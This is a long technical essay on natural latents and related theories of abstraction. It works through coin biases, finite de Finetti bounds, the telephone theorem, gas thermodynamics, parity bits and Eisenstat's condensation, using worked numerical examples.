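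| Flips in each batch | I(θ; one batch) | Redundancy error I(θ;X₂ ∣ X₁) | Mutual information between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 1.232 | 0.423 | 0.809 |
| 100 | 2.742 | 0.489 | 2.253 |
| 1,000 | 4.381 | 0.499 | 3.883 |

The error approaches half a bit from below, while the information the batches share keeps growing. The error therefore shrinks relative to the shared information, and in that sense the bias gets closer to being a natural latent.

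### Rounding the bias

To get a deterministic natural latent, Carol has to round the bias. Suppose she divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal ranges and lets Λ be the range that contains the bias. A batch leaves doubt about Λ only when the bias is close to a boundary between ranges. If the ranges are wide enough, a boundary at b adds about 2.6 √(b(1 − b)/n) bits to H(Λ|X₁).

The next table is for two batches of 1,000 flips, with all values except the number of ranges in bits.

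| Ranges | H(Λ) | I(Λ;X₁) | Redundancy error H(Λ ∣ X₁) | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.01 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 4.31 | 2.33 | 0.01 |

A single batch can't determine which finer range the bias falls in, while coarser ranges leave the batches dependent. For example, if we know only that the bias is between 0.6 and 0.7, seeing 690 heads in the first batch still makes a high count in the second more likely.

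Longer batches don't remove this conflict. With a million flips in each batch, ten ranges give a redundancy error of only 0.01 bits, but the mediation error rises to about 5.6 bits because the batches now share 8.9 bits of information. With about 500 ranges, the two errors are close again, at 0.51 and 0.56 bits, almost the same as with 16 ranges and a thousand flips.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die, "to reasonable precision", as a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 rolls. For a coin with a continuous bias, no way of dividing the bias into equal ranges brings both errors close to zero. The description is accurate only if "approximately" means that the errors are small compared with the information the batches share.

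The difficulty comes from the continuous prior. If Carol knew that the bias was either 0.4 or 0.6, the bias would mediate exactly, and a batch of 1,000 flips would leave less than a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about its value.

Even with a continuous prior, a coarse version of the bias translates well. With a million flips in each batch, the latent with ten ranges is a good redund, so any exact mediator Bob uses determines it to within 0.02 bits. Alice can count on Bob's model containing the first digit of the bias, although that digit accounts for less than half of what the batches have in common.

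### Why the observed frequencies fail

Wentworth and Lorell warned in 2023 against using the observed frequency of heads instead of the bias, which may seem simpler because the frequency is a function of the data and close to the bias. At the time, they were using weak redundancy, with each roll of a die as a separate observable.

Suppose Carol flips her coin 1,000 times, and the latent is the total number of heads. Someone who knows the total and 999 of the flips can work out the last flip by subtraction. Given only the other 999 flips, the last flip has 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average, so the redundancy error I(Λ;Xᵢ|X₋ᵢ) is 0.72 bits. If the latent is the coin's true bias instead, the error is about 0.0007 bits, a thousand times smaller.

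The total isn't a mediator either, because the flips aren't independent given the total: any 999 of them determine the last. The mediation error over all 1,000 flips is about 4.9 bits.

A draw from the posterior distribution of the bias, the resampled latent of the previous section, avoids both problems. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.015, or 15 heads. You can't tell from the draw whether there were 600 heads or 601, so it doesn't help you work out a missing flip. Like the bias, the draw is an exact mediator.

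The total and the draw differ only in their later digits, which contain information about individual flips in the total but mostly noise in the draw. Grouping the flips doesn't solve this problem for the exact total. With two batches of 1,000 flips, someone who knows the overall total and the first batch can calculate the number of heads in the second, which raises the redundancy error to 6.1 bits.

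### Finite sequences

De Finetti's theorem needs an infinite sequence. According to *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (2025), assuming exchangeability hardly differs from assuming independent draws from an unknown distribution when the sequence is infinite, but the difference may be vast when it is finite.

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman limited the difference in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If n variables are exchangeable, the first k of them are close to a mixture of independent, identically distributed ones. Diaconis and Freedman measure closeness by the variation distance, which is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If each variable has c possible values, the distance is at most

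2ck/n,

and for variables of any kind it is at most k(k − 1)/n. For the first 10 of 10,000 die rolls, the bounds are 0.012 and 0.009. For the first 100, they are 0.12 and 0.99, so the first bound is much better for longer stretches.

The proof compares two ways of drawing balls from an urn. Suppose we write each of the n results on a ball and put the balls in the urn. By exchangeability, given the urn's contents, the first k results are like k draws without replacement. Draws with replacement would be independent, and for small k they would seldom pick the same ball twice, so the two kinds of draw hardly differ. The observed frequencies, which failed as a latent over all n rolls, therefore come very close to mediating between the first few.

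Later work measures the gap by KL divergence, as the diagrams for natural latents do. Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem*, bound it for two-valued variables by

5k² ln n/(n − k)

in natural units, or nats, each of which is 1.44 bits. For 10 out of 1,000 flips, this comes to 5 bits, which is too loose to be useful. It does go to zero as n grows, which is enough to recover de Finetti's original theorem.

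Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2023), in *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems*, improve the bound to

[k(k − 1)/(2(n − k + 1))] H(X₁),

or 0.045 bits for the same flips. Their proof builds a latent from the later flips. Consider the information that the first i − 1 flips give about flip i for someone who has also seen m of the later flips. By exchangeability, any unseen flip could take the place of flip i. Adding up the terms for m = 0, 1, …, n − k therefore gives, by the chain rule, the information between the first i − 1 flips and a long run of others. This can't exceed (i − 1)H(X₁), however many terms there are, so the average term is small when n is large. For a suitable m, those m flips come close to mediating between the first k.

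Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, prove a bound for variables of any kind,

ln(nᵏ (n − k)!/n!),

and review a sharper one for variables with c values,

(c − 1)k(k − 1)/(2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)).

For the 10 flips, these are 0.065 and 0.00007 bits. The second has the best possible dependence on k and n.

All these bounds concern averages or the probabilities of whole events. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (Ye, Bergh and Datta, 2026) bounds the ratio between each outcome's actual probability and its probability under the mixture. If each variable has d values and dk is less than n, any sequence of k results is at most 1/(1 − dk/n) times as likely as it is under the mixture. For the first 100 of 1,000 coin flips, this factor is 1.25, compared with about 168 from the best earlier bound.

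A copy of all but one of the results is always a mediator. These theorems show that a much simpler latent, a single distribution that applies to every roll, is nearly a mediator too.

### One red ball and one blue

The mixture can fail completely for a sequence of only two draws. If someone draws both balls without replacement from an urn containing one red ball and one blue ball, the results are red then blue or blue then red, each with probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable.

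Suppose the two draws were a mixture of independent draws with probability p of red. Two reds never occur, so the average of p² must be zero, which means p is 0 with certainty. Two blues never occur either, so the average of (1 − p)² must also be zero, which means p is 1 with certainty. These contradict each other, so the draws can't be such a mixture. Diaconis gave this example in 1977.

The closest mixture is a pair of independent fair draws, which gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. The KL divergence from it is 1 bit, which equals Gavalakis and colleagues' general bound for n = k = 2.

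Yet the draws have an exact natural latent, the colour of the first ball. Either draw is enough to determine it, because the second ball is always the other colour. Given the latent, both draws are fixed and therefore independent.

De Finetti's mixture requires the draws to be independent and identically distributed given the parameter, while mediation requires only independence given the latent. Given the latent here, the first ball is certainly red and the second certainly blue, or the reverse, so the draws are not identically distributed.

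With two balls of each colour, two draws match with probability 1/3. A mixture is still impossible, because draws with a shared p match with probability at least 1/2. But if we swap the names of the colours for the second draw only, the draws match with probability 2/3 and have the same joint distribution as two flips of Carol's coin. Relabelling one observable makes no difference to natural latents, so any approximate natural latent for her flips is also one for the draws, with the same error. One exact mediator is a hidden number p, uniform between 0 and 1, where the first ball is red with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p.

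### What the parameter refers to

De Finetti took probabilities to be degrees of belief and didn't regard θ as a hidden property of the coin. In *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*, Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) date both this subjective approach and his work on exchangeable events to 1927–1931, when he worked at Italy's statistics institute in Rome.

In the 1928 paper, he derives the distribution of θ from the probabilities of observable results. The average of θᵐ is the probability that the first m flips are all heads, and the averages for all m together determine the distribution. Carol's uniform prior, for example, is equivalent to assigning probability 1/(m + 1) to m heads in a row, for every m. On this reading, a statement about the bias summarizes what she expects from the flips.

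He took a similar view of the laws of nature. In *Probabilism*, he argues that they keep their practical value as "laws of thought" for forecasting, whether or not it means anything to call them true.

Wentworth and Lorell's definition of a latent fits this view because it doesn't require a hidden cause. Someone who believes the coin has a real physical bias can use the same math, since the theorem doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from.

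Exchangeability also relaxes the requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Suppose Alice thinks all biases are equally likely, while Bob expects the coin to be nearly fair. They give different probabilities to almost every sequence of flips. But if both consider an infinite sequence exchangeable, the limiting frequency of heads is an exact natural latent for each of them, and they calculate it the same way. If Bob instead thinks that heads tend to come in streaks, the order of the flips matters to him, and the limiting frequency may no longer account for all the dependence between flips.

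## A box of gas and a slow Markov chain: from information at a distance to redundancy

In 2020, Wentworth asked what makes a good summary of a complicated system. His first answer was that it keeps the information that is relevant to things far away. Problems with that answer led him to redundancy in 2022 and to natural latents in 2023.

### What still matters far away

An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only each star's total mass and centre of mass matter. Similarly, someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the last few miles knowing only which highway they will take and roughly when they will arrive. The March 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* uses these examples to motivate a definition.

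Each variable X has a set of variables that count as nearby, and Y stands for all the others. A summary f(X) is an abstraction of X if it predicts Y as well as X itself does:

P[Y|X] = P[Y|f(X)].

*Public Static* (June 2020) explains why such a summary can be small. X affects Y only through the variables in between, and noise in those variables erases most of the detail. The post also explains why the definition mentions distance. If we could choose which questions a summary has to answer, any summary would count as good, because we could choose only the questions it answers.

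When we apply the definition to many variables, far-apart variables are independent given their summaries. This resembles mediation, but each variable has its own summary, and the summaries needn't agree. If a bit and its noisy copy are far apart, each is its own smallest summary, and the two differ 18% of the time. A summary always exists, because P[Y|X] can serve as one.

### The telephone theorem

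*The Telephone Theorem* (August 2021) takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → … be a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases along the chain and can't be negative, so if it starts finite, it approaches a limit and the loss at each step approaches zero. If no information about M₀ is lost between Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁, there are functions with fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and their common value carries all the information that either variable has about M₀. Information that survives indefinitely must therefore be carried by quantities that the chain conserves, at least in the limit.

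The equation has the form of the stochastic redundancy conditions for two observables, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁, with M₀ as the latent. If no information disappears, then once either observable is known, the other doesn't help predict M₀.

In a physical system, the links of the chain are layers, such as successive shells of air around a hot toaster. Each layer has to separate everything inside it from everything outside. The layers can also be snapshots of the whole system at successive times.

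The conservation needn't be exact at any finite stage. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, with an independent error of about 1 millimetre in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and keep doing this for each new generation. No string is exactly as long as its parent, but some information about the original length survives forever because the errors average out. After ten generations there are 1,024 strings, and the average length in the next generation will differ from the average of these by about 0.02 millimetres. In the long run, the average is as good as a single measurement of the original string with an error of 1 millimetre.

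In a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*, Leon Lang gave a summary that he called uncharitable. The function fₙ in the proof is just P[M₀|Mₙ], the prediction of M₀ from Mₙ. So half of the theorem is the tautology that anyone who wants to predict M₀ can keep the prediction and discard everything else. The other half is that a chain can't keep losing information forever. Neither half identifies the conserved quantities in a particular system.

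### A slow chain

The theorem also doesn't cover information that lasts a long time but not forever. Suppose a system has 64 states in two groups of 32, and is equally likely to start in any state. At each step, it has a one-in-a-million chance of jumping to a random state in the other group. Otherwise, it is equally likely to stay where it is or to move to a random state in its own group.

The observables are the starting state, X₀, and the state t steps later, Xₜ. The latent Λ is the group that contains X₀, so X₀ determines it exactly. The table gives the remaining quantities in bits.

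| Steps | I(X₀;Xₜ) | Mediation error | Redundancy error H(Λ ∣ Xₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.60 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.561 | 0 | 0.439 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.987 |

After 1,000 steps, the probability that the system is in the other group is almost exactly 0.001, and h(0.001) is 0.011 bits. The mediation error is less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ bits, and it isn't exactly zero only because the system might have stayed in its starting state throughout. Nearly all of the one bit that distinguished the groups remains after the 5 bits that distinguished the states within a group have gone.

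Between 4 and 10,000 steps, both errors are below 0.1 bits, so the group is a good approximate natural latent. If Bob's latent is the state at step 500, it mediates exactly between the start and step 1,000, because the chain has to pass through it. By the approximate theorem, Bob's latent must determine Alice's group label to within 0.011 bits, and the actual error is 0.006 bits.

The telephone theorem, by contrast, concerns only the limit, and in the limit this chain loses all its information. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner raised this problem in a 2023 critique, using the example of a spinning gear. The gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would erase all trace of that speed long before it reached another galaxy. They argued that most of the abstractions people care about are like this, so theorems about infinite distance don't cover them.

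### The gas

A gas in a sealed, insulated box behaves much like the slow chain. The exact positions and velocities of the molecules correspond to the state, and the conserved quantities (energy, number of molecules and volume) correspond to the group. Collisions cause the mixing. If each collision multiplies an error by 100, an error of one part in 10²⁰ grows to full size after ten collisions. A molecule of air has several billion collisions a second.

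Most predictions about the gas therefore depend on later and later digits of its initial state. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* attributes different observers' shared concepts to this sensitivity rather than to the small size of molecules. Even a superintelligence would have to measure the conserved quantities and fall back on a Boltzmann distribution, the spread of molecular states that those quantities imply.

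This argument needs some noise or imprecision. If the molecules followed deterministic, reversible laws and the observables were their exact positions and velocities, each snapshot would determine every other. The natural latent would then be the complete state of the gas. *The Telephone Theorem* appeals to quantum uncertainty, which chaos amplifies.

The observables can also be separate chunks of gas at a single moment. Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as a standard example of a natural latent. If the pressure can vary too, the latent has to include both. Even a cubic micrometre of ordinary air, which contains about 25 million molecules, is enough to estimate both. If we treat the air as an ideal gas, the molecules' speeds determine its temperature to within about 0.05 degrees, and their speeds and number together determine its pressure to within about 0.03%.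 Given the temperature and pressure, distant chunks are nearly independent.

As with the bias of a coin, the stochastic redundancy error for temperature is about half a bit however large the chunks are, but this is small compared with the chunks' mutual information. Two separate cubic millimetres of air each determine the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. If the temperature could initially have been anything within a 100-degree range, the two volumes have about 23 bits of mutual information.

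If the chunks fill the box, the exact total energy is a worse latent over space than the temperature, for the same reason that the exact number of heads was worse than the coin's bias. The total energy doesn't have this problem as a latent over time, because every snapshot of an isolated gas has the same total energy.

### Redundancy by resampling

The telephone theorem also gives a separate summary for each sequence of layers. The information that reaches the far side of a room might differ from the information that reaches the ceiling. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (February 2022) tries to replace all these summaries with one, using a definition that doesn't mention distance. It starts with values for all the variables, picks one variable at random, redraws its value from its distribution given the others, and repeats this many times. Redundant information is whatever the final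 values still tell us about the initial ones.

This method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, is a standard way to draw samples from a complicated distribution. Statisticians normally want the process to lose all information about where it started, but here we are interested in the information it can't lose.

In the field of tulips and sunflowers, redrawing a tulip's colour given its height yields a tulip colour, and redrawing its height given its colour yields a tulip height. Each redraw moves along a row or column of the grid, as the search for groups does, so only the group label survives. So for two observables, the information that survives any number of redraws is the largest redund.

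Small errors destroy this kind of redundancy as well. If one variable is a coin flip and the other is an accurate record of it, redrawing each from the other preserves the result. But if the record is wrong 10% of the time, the coin matches its original value only 50.6% of the time after ten redraws of each.

Adding more variables slows the loss. Suppose the variables are the length of a stick and a million independent measurements of it, each with an error of 1 centimetre. In each round, we redraw the length and then all the measurements. The average of the measurements drifts by about 0.014 centimetres in 100 rounds, but by about 1.4 centimetres in a million. An exact answer would need infinitely many variables and infinitely many rounds, and the result depends on which limit we take first. The post leaves that question to a mathematician.

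The post's main theorem is that variables far apart in a network are independent given the information that survives resampling, whichever layers lie between them. The argument is that information can travel far only if every layer contains it, so when one variable is redrawn, the other layers restore what it held. But the proof relies on an earlier claim that variables that interact only with their neighbours still do so given the surviving information. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported that, according to Wentworth, the proof of that claim was wrong.

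Resampling also has the same difficulty with the slow chain as the telephone theorem, because the new definition replaces an infinite distance with an infinite number of redraws. If the two variables are X₀ and X₁₀₀₀, each redraw has a one in a thousand chance of changing the group. The label usually survives a hundred redraws, but after ten thousand nothing is left of it.

### What natural latents changed

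In December 2022 Wentworth looked instead for the smallest latent that makes all the variables independent. For two observables, as we saw with the field of flowers, any exact latent of this kind is also a redund. The 2023 definition requires both properties.

The mediation and redundancy conditions remove the limits, because each has an error in bits that we can calculate for two observables and a finite number of steps, as in the table for the slow chain. The main theorem's error bounds hold at any distance, and its proof doesn't need a network of neighbours. The theorem also implies that deterministic natural latents are nearly unique, which the earlier definitions didn't guarantee.

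The main loss is that a natural latent may not exist, whereas the 2020 definition always produces a summary and resampling always gives a result, even if the result is that nothing survives. The new definition also doesn't describe how neighbouring parts interact, which the flawed step in the 2022 proof was meant to cover. Distance still matters in practice. Adjacent chunks of gas exchange molecules, so temperature and pressure don't fully mediate between them, and anyone who applies the definition has to choose chunks with gaps in between.

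Natural latents answer two of the 2023 critique's main objections. One was the reliance on infinite limits, and the other was that several central claims had only proof sketches. Wentworth agreed at the time that the finite case was the right one to study, and later said it had been harder than expected.

The critics' third objection was that none of the theorems limits the size of the summary. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* had called it "basically proven" that a summary much simpler than the system captures what is relevant far away. But a chain that copies its whole message at every step, for example, conserves all of it. Wentworth conceded that the claim had been too strong. The new definition helps only a little. A natural latent can't have much more entropy than the mutual information between two observables, but that mutual information can be enormous, as with the million-bit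 channel.

Two objections remain. The first is that every version of the definition depends on how one divides the system into variables. The second is that mutual information doesn't account for how hard something is to compute. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent is Alice's latent scrambled by such a function, his determines hers with zero error, but nobody could compute hers from his in practice.

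In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth connects the older and newer ideas. Information that travels a long way must be approximately conserved, which in terms of natural latents means it must be redundant across many times or places. In the slow chain, for example, if the state at step 1,000 reveals the starting group, every earlier state must reveal it at least as well, because the information had to pass through all of them.

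A variable can satisfy redundancy without capturing all the information that distant parts of a system share. You can usually tell from any chunk of a gas whether the gas is above 50 °C, but if you know only this, you can still learn more about one chunk by measuring another. Mediation ensures that no such information is left out, because a mediator determines every redund.

The update also lists what natural latents don't provide, including a natural way to represent the information they identify. They can indicate which variables belong in a high-level law, such as temperature, pressure and density for the gas, but not how those variables are related.

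## Parity bits, donuts and clusters: how the division into observables matters

Two natural latents over the same observables nearly determine each other. But grouping the data differently, or keeping only some of its features, may change the natural latent completely or eliminate it.

### Three bits

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be their parity, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The possible combinations are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. The three bits are interchangeable, since any two are independent and each is the parity of the other two.

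Suppose each bit is a separate observable. Any two of the four combinations have one bit in common, so the search for groups puts all four together, and only a constant satisfies strong redundancy. Its mediation error is

Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit,

so the bits have no exact natural latent of the strong kind.

If we now treat the pair (X₁, X₂) as one observable and X₃ as the other, X₃ is an exact natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. The pair determines X₃, and X₃ determines itself. The two observables are also independent given X₃, because the second is then fixed. The other two groupings work the same way.

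| Observables | Redundancy | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ and X₃ | Strong | None |
| (X₁, X₂) and X₃ | Strong | X₃ |
| (X₁, X₃) and X₂ | Strong | X₂ |
| (X₂, X₃) and X₁ | Strong | X₁ |
| X₁, X₂ and X₃ | Weak | All three bits |

The last row holds because any two bits determine the whole triple, and nothing is left to be dependent once the triple is known.

If Alice groups the first two bits and Bob groups the last two, each finds an exact natural latent, but the two latents are independent. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the latents are over different observables. If ten bits are random except that their total parity is even, there are 511 ways to divide them into two groups. For each division, the natural latent is the parity of either group, and any two of the 511 latents are independent.

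We therefore can't speak of "the" natural latent of a dataset without specifying the observables and the form of redundancy. Grouping the answers on the knowledge test was harmless because every answer was a noisy sign of the same thing. But grouping the parity bits creates an observable that reveals something neither of its members reveals alone.

A commenter on *Natural Latents the Concepts* argues that everyday objects have this property too. The state of one atom is compatible with a dog, a cat or an elephant, and a precisely engineered nanomachine might have no small part that reveals what the whole is doing. A reply concedes that strong redundancy over atoms is too strict, but adds that weak redundancy is too lenient, because you can remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog.

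The reply considers an intermediate condition, under which most random samples of 2% of the atoms would be enough to recover the latent. Ideally, such a latent would also nearly mediate between the atoms, but parity tricks can prevent this. The reply argues that these tricks need enormous variables and suggests excluding them by limiting variable size, but that seems unlikely to work. Adi Shamir's 1979 method for sharing secrets can split a message among a million variables of only about 20 bits each, so that any 20,000 of them reveal the message and any 19,999 reveal nothing about it. Given the message, the variables are still strongly dependent, because any 19,999 of them determine all the rest.

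### Donuts

In the 2023 discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math*, Rimon described an office that gets three boxes of donuts every day. The ratio of big to small donuts is the same in all three boxes. Boxes 1 and 2 also share a ratio of vanilla to chocolate, while box 3 has a different one. Rimon imagined taking a donut from each box and asked whether the extra correlation between the first two donuts rules out a natural latent, even though all three boxes share a size ratio.

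One donut reveals little about a ratio, so let each observable be a whole box. Let S record whether the donuts are mostly big or mostly small, F whether boxes 1 and 2 are mostly vanilla or mostly chocolate, and G the same for box 3. If these are independent fair bits and we ignore everything else about the boxes, then

X₁ = (S, F), X₂ = (S, F), X₃ = (S, G).

The largest redund is S, but it leaves 1 bit of dependence between the first two boxes. The pair (S, F) is a mediator, but the third box doesn't determine F. So no exact natural latent exists under strong redundancy. Under weak redundancy, (S, F) is a natural latent, because any two boxes include at least one of the first two, and either of those determines both S and F.

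One respondent proposed splitting each donut into a size and a flavour. The three sizes then have a natural latent, S, and the flavours become part of the rest of the world. The same respondent objected that if we can choose features freely, we can search almost any collection of things for features that have a natural latent. A method for finding abstractions should find one in a thousand trees but none in a mixture of trees, car tyres, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. But nearly everything is slightly correlated with everything else, so a free choice of features would probably turn up something in the mixture too.

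Any redund Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) becomes an exact natural latent if we keep only the features f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) as observables. Both features equal Λ, so they are independent given Λ, and the mediation condition no longer excludes any redund. For example, whether a gas is above 50 °C isn't a natural latent over two chunks of the gas, but it is one over two thermometers that show this and nothing else about the gas.

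Even with this freedom, independent observables have only a trivial natural latent, because features computed from separate observables are also independent. This limit disappears if a feature can be computed from several observables at once.

The respondent suggested rejecting features that keep too little of the original entropy. That would rule out thermometer readings, which keep almost none of the entropy of the molecules, even though temperature is one of the best examples of a natural latent. A better check is how much of the *shared* information the features lose. If we reduce two observables to a redund, the loss is I(X₁;X₂) − H(Λ), which, as in the field of flowers, equals the redund's mediation error over the original observables. This check therefore brings back the mediation condition, which the split was supposed to get around. The size ratio passes if the observables are sizes,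 but has an error of 1 bit if they are boxes.

### Subgroups

Another commenter objected that mediation demands too much of a general concept. Women resemble one another more than they resemble humans in general, and so do children and members of an ethnic group. A concept of "human" that contains only what all humans share leaves these correlations unexplained. To explain them, it would have to describe every subgroup on Earth, which the commenter found ugly and not what the word is supposed to mean.

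Subgroups make individuals dependent only when something about the subgroup is uncertain. If you already know the distribution of children's heights, measuring one child doesn't help you predict the height of another, unrelated child. If you don't know the distribution, it does help, so a mediator has to include the distribution, which no adult's height will reveal.

*Natural Latents the Concepts* deals with a similar difficulty about dogs. Any one dog may have three legs, so the post uses random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, not sorted by breed, as its observables. Each set is large enough to estimate the general statistics of dogs, which restores redundancy. But the natural latent then describes the whole population, including its common breeds, as predicted in the objection.

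How much the description contains depends on the size of the sets. Suppose one dog in 10,000 belongs to a rare breed whose coats are either all rough or all smooth, with equal probability, so seeing one member reveals which. Two sets that both include the breed are still dependent if the latent leaves out the coat type, but if the latent includes it, a set without the breed can't determine the latent. The table gives the resulting errors in bits.

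| Dogs in each set | Mediation error if the coat is left out | Redundancy error if it is included |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.368 |
| 100,000 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |

The rare breed's coat clearly belongs in the latent for sets of 100,000 dogs and clearly doesn't for sets of 1,000. For sets of 10,000, including it and leaving it out both give a large error.

A different approach uses a hierarchy. One commenter on *Natural Latents the Concepts* points out that individual trees have no natural latent, because firs share more with one another than with acacias. But one can treat the concepts "fir", "acacia" and "elm" as observables, and "tree" may be a natural latent over those. This works only if the kinds of tree are independent given "tree". Firs and pines share more than firs and elms do, so the hierarchy needs further levels, each with its own observables.

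Both approaches also seem circular, since you need the concept of a dog to collect sets of dogs. One reply is that a clustering algorithm has the same circularity, because it uses the properties of each cluster to decide what belongs in it, and uses the members to estimate those properties. This gives two equations with two unknowns, which usually have only a few solutions. The choice of measurements is a separate problem, and the reply there is that many different measurements, such as genomes, fur and barks, give the same clusters. The commenter who raised the objection had already answered that we know to look at those only because we know what dogs are like. One can still test for stability across measurements, and the parity bits would fail.

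### Who chooses the division?

One defence is that the world supplies a rough division. An agent's sensors and actuators each occupy a small region, and causes act locally, so the obvious observables are small chunks of space and time. Agents could still use larger or smaller chunks.

For a gas, that remaining freedom doesn't matter, because any two large, well-separated chunks have the same natural latent. But if the three parity bits are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, locality doesn't favour grouping any one pair. It doesn't separate a donut's size from its flavour either, since both are in the same place. Nor does it pick out the random sets of dogs, which are scattered all over the world. Grouping dogs by country instead would give a different latent, because many breeds are local.

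Another reply is that different latents are natural over different parts of the world. What cats have in common is natural over all cats, while one cat's genome is natural over that cat's cells. The donut example fits this well, since (S, F) is the natural latent over boxes 1 and 2, S is the natural latent over boxes 1 and 3, and the two don't conflict.

The difficulty is the number of parts. Twenty observables have 1,048,555 subsets with at least two members, even before anyone groups them. A commenter on *Natural Latents the Concepts* notes that grey dogs with three legs have a latent of their own, and that no system could learn all such latents. One proposal is that latents spread over larger regions are more likely to matter, unless an agent expects to spend a lot of time near something in particular. A critic answered that a mouse needs to avoid the cat in its own house, and that what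 all cats share may not be what matters about them. The exception covers the mouse's case, but it also makes the choice of latents depend on the agent, so two agents could reasonably keep track of different ones.

A third defence is that agents don't need a uniquely correct division. Alice's guarantee, as Wentworth and Lorell formulate it, covers any latent of Bob's that mediates over the observables he and Alice agree on. They need to agree on only one division, and it can be finer than the one Alice uses to find her latent. If the observables are independent given Bob's latent, then so are separate groups of them and features computed from those groups. His latent therefore determines every natural latent over any such groups or features.

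In the parity example, any mediator over the three separate bits determines X₁, X₂ and X₃, so Bob has all three competing answers. Any mediator over the three boxes of donuts determines both S and F.

This defence holds up best, but Bob has to explain more dependence as the division gets finer. For example, a mediator between neighbouring chunks of gas has to contain much more than the temperature. Alice also can't learn from the theorem which of the many latents determined by Bob's latent are worth having words for.

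### One latent for every subset

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed condensation, a theory of concepts that doesn't require choosing a grouping. It uses a latent Λ_A for every non-empty subset A of the observables, rather than a single latent. Most of these latents can be constant. The only strict requirement is that the latents whose subsets include a given observable together determine it.

Eisenstat scores such a system by how much someone has to read to answer questions. To recover the observables in a subset B, a reader looks up every latent whose subset overlaps B. The cost is

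cost(B) = Σ H(Λ_A | latents of all larger subsets that contain A),

where the sum is over every A that overlaps B. The conditioning is fair because the reader has to look up those larger subsets' latents anyway. The latents that the reader looks up determine the observables in B, so the cost can't be less than H(X_B), the joint entropy of those observables. A condensation is perfect if the cost equals this minimum for every B.

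*Elementary Condensation* gives a small example. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Three words are then drawn independently, each equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is 1 bit, and each word adds 1 bit of its own. The table compares how many bits three ways of storing this information use.

| System of latents | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
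|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word stored whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic attached to words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic attached to all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Minimum, H(X_B) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Storing each word whole means reading the topic again for every word. In the second system, word 1 still needs its own copy of the topic, so a reader who needs words 1 and 2 reads the topic twice. Only the third system is perfect. The score therefore depends on both what a latent contains and which observables it is about.

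A larger example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. Suppose each cluster has nine points and each group has two clusters. Suppose also that a group's location takes 3 bits to specify, a cluster's location within its group takes 2, and a point's place within its cluster takes 4. If each point's coordinates reveal all three, the obvious latents form a perfect condensation. There is one for each group, cluster and point, and the other 69 billion or so subsets of points have constant latents. Reading the latents for one point takes 9 bits, and reading those for two points in the same cluster takes 13.

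Other models can predict the points equally well but score much worse. A neural network might generate all 36 points from a single code, in which case answering any question takes the full 158 bits. A model that generates the points one after another, each from all the earlier ones, can answer a question about the first point with 9 bits but needs 158 for a question about the last.

In the original version of the example, the clusters also share one of three shapes. One point isn't enough to determine the shape, so answering a question about a single point takes up to 1.58 bits more than the minimum. This illustrates the general conditions for a perfect condensation. Every observable in a subset A must determine Λ_A on its own, which is strong redundancy over A. Given the latents of the larger subsets that contain A, Λ_A must also be independent of all other latents except those of subsets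 within A.

The donuts meet these conditions without anyone splitting them into features. The size ratio S belongs to all three boxes, F belongs to the first two, and G belongs to the third. Answering each question takes the minimum.

Condensation doesn't help with the parity bits. If we store each bit separately, every question takes the minimum number of bits except the one about all three, which takes 3 instead of 2. We can instead store only X₁ and X₂ and attach each of them to X₃ as well. The question about all three then takes 2 bits, but so does the one about X₃ alone, whose minimum is 1. There are three systems of this second kind, depending on which bit we leave out. All four systems exceed the minimum by 1 bit on one question, so the score gives little reason to prefer any of them.

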